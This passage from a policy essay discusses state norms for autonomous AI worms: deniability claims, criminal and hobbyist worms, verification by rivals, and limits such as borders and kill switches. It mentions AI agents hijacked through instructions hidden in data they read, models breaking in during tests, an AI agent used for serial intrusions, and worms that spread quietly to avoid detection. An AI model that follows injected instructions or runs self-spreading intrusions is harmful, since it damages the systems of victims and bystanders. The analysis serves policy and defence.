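No government appears to have excused a cyber operation by saying that its AI agent got out of control, so how others would receive this excuse is partly guesswork. It would probably not protect a government from blame for a worm that did wide damage, because it would confirm the kind of recklessness that others accused Russia of over NotPetya. The government would also have to admit that the worm was its own, which Russia never did, so it would have little reason to use the excuse until others had proved it was responsible.

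The excuse might still be useful at that point, because intent matters more for retaliation than for blame. A victim considering an airstrike will want to know whether the attack was deliberate, and some doubt may be enough to prevent the strike. A leader who thinks they can create that doubt has less to fear from releasing a worm, even if diplomatic complaints continue for years.

Lohn suggests that defenders who captured an AI agent might learn more about its purpose by questioning it than they could from ordinary malware. Written instructions to stay out of civilian networks would support a claim of accident, while instructions to spread as widely as possible would refute it. But an operator who can update the agent remotely can change its orders, and a guilty operator could plant reassuring instructions for investigators to find.

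A government could also claim that someone else had taken over its agent. This would sometimes be true, because AI systems are easy to manipulate. An attacker can hide instructions in data that an agent will read, and Lohn expects attackers to use this method to turn other people's harmless agents into proxies.

OpenAI and Anthropic set a fairly demanding example in 2026 when they disclosed their models' break-ins and changed how they ran their tests. A state that blamed its agent but did neither would be less convincing. Governments might come to accept that excuse only from states that gave prompt warning and helped with the clean-up, which would be the beginning of a norm. If they accepted it from any state, an AI worm could cause less diplomatic trouble for the state that released it than NotPetya caused for Russia.

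### Lone hackers and the Conficker gang

Of the 17 major worms on the list Halstead and Righetti use, 13 appeared before 2005. They attribute eight of these to individual hackers, though five of those attributions are uncertain. One came from a group, and the makers of the other four are unknown. ILOVEYOU, which spread by email in 2000, infected about 50 million machines and corrupted documents. It took an estimated two weeks of one person's work. Some of the makers of these early worms seem to have wanted to cause damage or show off their skill.

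Few of the reasons that restrain states apply to such people. They have no embassy to lose and no spying operation to protect, and they may not care which countries a worm reaches. They do risk prosecution, but that won't deter all of them.

Better security was the main reason lone hackers stopped releasing damaging worms after 2005. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry and NotPetya each probably took at least a year of skilled work. Anyone could download the leaked NSA tools, but no lone hacker is known to have used them in a worm as damaging as those two, so building the rest of a worm must be fairly hard too. However, Halstead and Righetti think an AI that can write elite exploits would probably be good at the other programming as well. If so, the same advance could let lone hackers both get past better security and build the rest of the worm.

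Criminal gangs have had more to lose. The Ukrainian gang behind Conficker, a worm that spread without any action by users, wanted to make money from the ten million machines it infected. But the worm spread much further than the gang intended, and security specialists around the world began watching. The network became "too hot to use", in a phrase Halstead and Righetti quote.

The gang could have done great harm with the network, so leaving it unused was restraint, but the motive was fear of the police. Other gangs have been cautious for similar reasons. The ransomware group BlackMatter avoids certain sectors. Russia rarely prosecutes cybercriminals, but it arrested members of the DarkSide group after their attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, caused a diplomatic dispute. Worms are also awkward for collecting ransoms, because bargaining with thousands of small victims takes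 more work than bargaining with a few large ones.

AI could weaken both of these restraints. An agent could negotiate with thousands of victims at once, and a worm could avoid Conficker's notoriety by spreading slowly. Dubber and Lazar expect a well-designed worm to do so, and describe it putting small loaders on most machines and the full program only on those with spare computing power. If nobody notices ten million infections, the gang has less reason not to use them.

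A limit among states would not bind criminal gangs or hobbyists directly, though states could make it harder for them to release self-spreading AI by arresting gangs they now tolerate and by keeping their own tools from leaking. Hobbyists could also weaken the limit. If they released AI worms every month, a state could hide its own among them, and a breach would no longer stand out.

### What rivals could see

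A worm that a state builds but never releases leaves nothing for rivals to find, so they can only check limits on what turns up on victims' machines. Private companies analysed most of the worms discussed here and published their findings, so uninvolved governments do not have to rely on the victim's word.

A captured AI worm might be easier to interpret than older malware because its instructions to the model would probably be in ordinary language. Analysts could also run it in a sealed network and watch what it did on a machine that appeared to belong to a hospital, though they would need many trials because the model might behave differently each time. Dubber and Lazar want researchers to develop decoy systems that would lure copies into such networks. In Guan and colleagues' design, most infected machines hold no model, so a copy taken from one of them would be incomplete.

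### Three candidate limits

| Limit | What outsiders could check | How an earlier worm would fare |
|---|---|---|
| No self-copying | Whether a captured program copies itself | Stuxnet, NotPetya and PlugX would all break it |
| No self-copying outside a defined network | Where copies turn up | HermeticWizard would probably keep it; NotPetya might, if "network" means whatever a company has connected |
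| No release without a tested means of stopping | Whether the program contains such a means, and whether anyone uses it | PlugX had a working command to delete itself, which its operators did not use to end the outbreak |

A ban on self-copying is the clearest of the three and fits Schelling's argument that tacit limits should differ in kind from the alternatives. But Chinese and Russian spies would have to give up worms they already use, and they have little reason to. A narrower ban would cover only worms that use an AI model to work out how to get into new machines. Nobody has reported a state releasing one, so governments would be giving up a possible weapon rather than an established practice, which is usually easier.

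Even the narrow ban has gaps. A program would not count as a worm if a person approved every break-in, and a victim could not tell whether anyone had. The ban would also allow a central agent to break into one machine after another without leaving copies of itself, as Claude did for the Chinese group in 2025. Such an agent could do much the same damage as a worm, but its operator could stop it by switching off one system.

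Limiting self-copying to a defined network is closer to what armed forces might accept in wartime, and HermeticWizard's address filter suggests that Russian programmers already write such boundaries. But only the makers know where the boundary is. Rivals would need one they could all recognise without being told, and the target country's borders are the obvious choice, much like the river in Schelling's map exercise. Any copy found in a third country would then be a breach, whatever its makers had intended, so NotPetya would clearly have broken this limit.

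Such a limit would not protect the country under attack, and even a careful state might break it by accident. Companies' private network links cross borders, and a worm cannot always determine which country it is in. SnakeDisk, for example, defaults to Thailand whenever it cannot look up its location. An adaptive worm would also have ways to cross borders that its makers could not anticipate. Some states might respond by not using AI worms at all, in which case the limit would work like the narrow ban.

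Requiring a tested way to stop a worm addresses loss of control most directly, but outsiders can only partly verify it. An expiry date is the easiest feature to verify, since analysts can set a computer's clock forward and see whether the worm stops. A stop command is harder to verify, because a secret key that kept criminals from using it would also keep anyone else from using it to stop the worm. A worm that rewrites its own code might also lose either feature after analysts had tested their copy.

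Outsiders could not tell whether anyone had tested the mechanism before release, and a test on a few dozen machines would prove little about how it would behave on the internet. Dubber and Lazar expect competition to push states into using autonomous agents before fully testing them, which this limit forbids. The limit would work better as an internal rule that each government adopted to protect its own country, since it is useful even if rivals ignore it.

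But rivals could see whether an escaped worm stopped. Stuxnet's makers apparently never used the worm's uninstall routine on bystanders' computers. If a government shut down its worm within hours of it reaching a third country, it would show that it was able and willing to stop it, even if it never admitted that the worm was its own.
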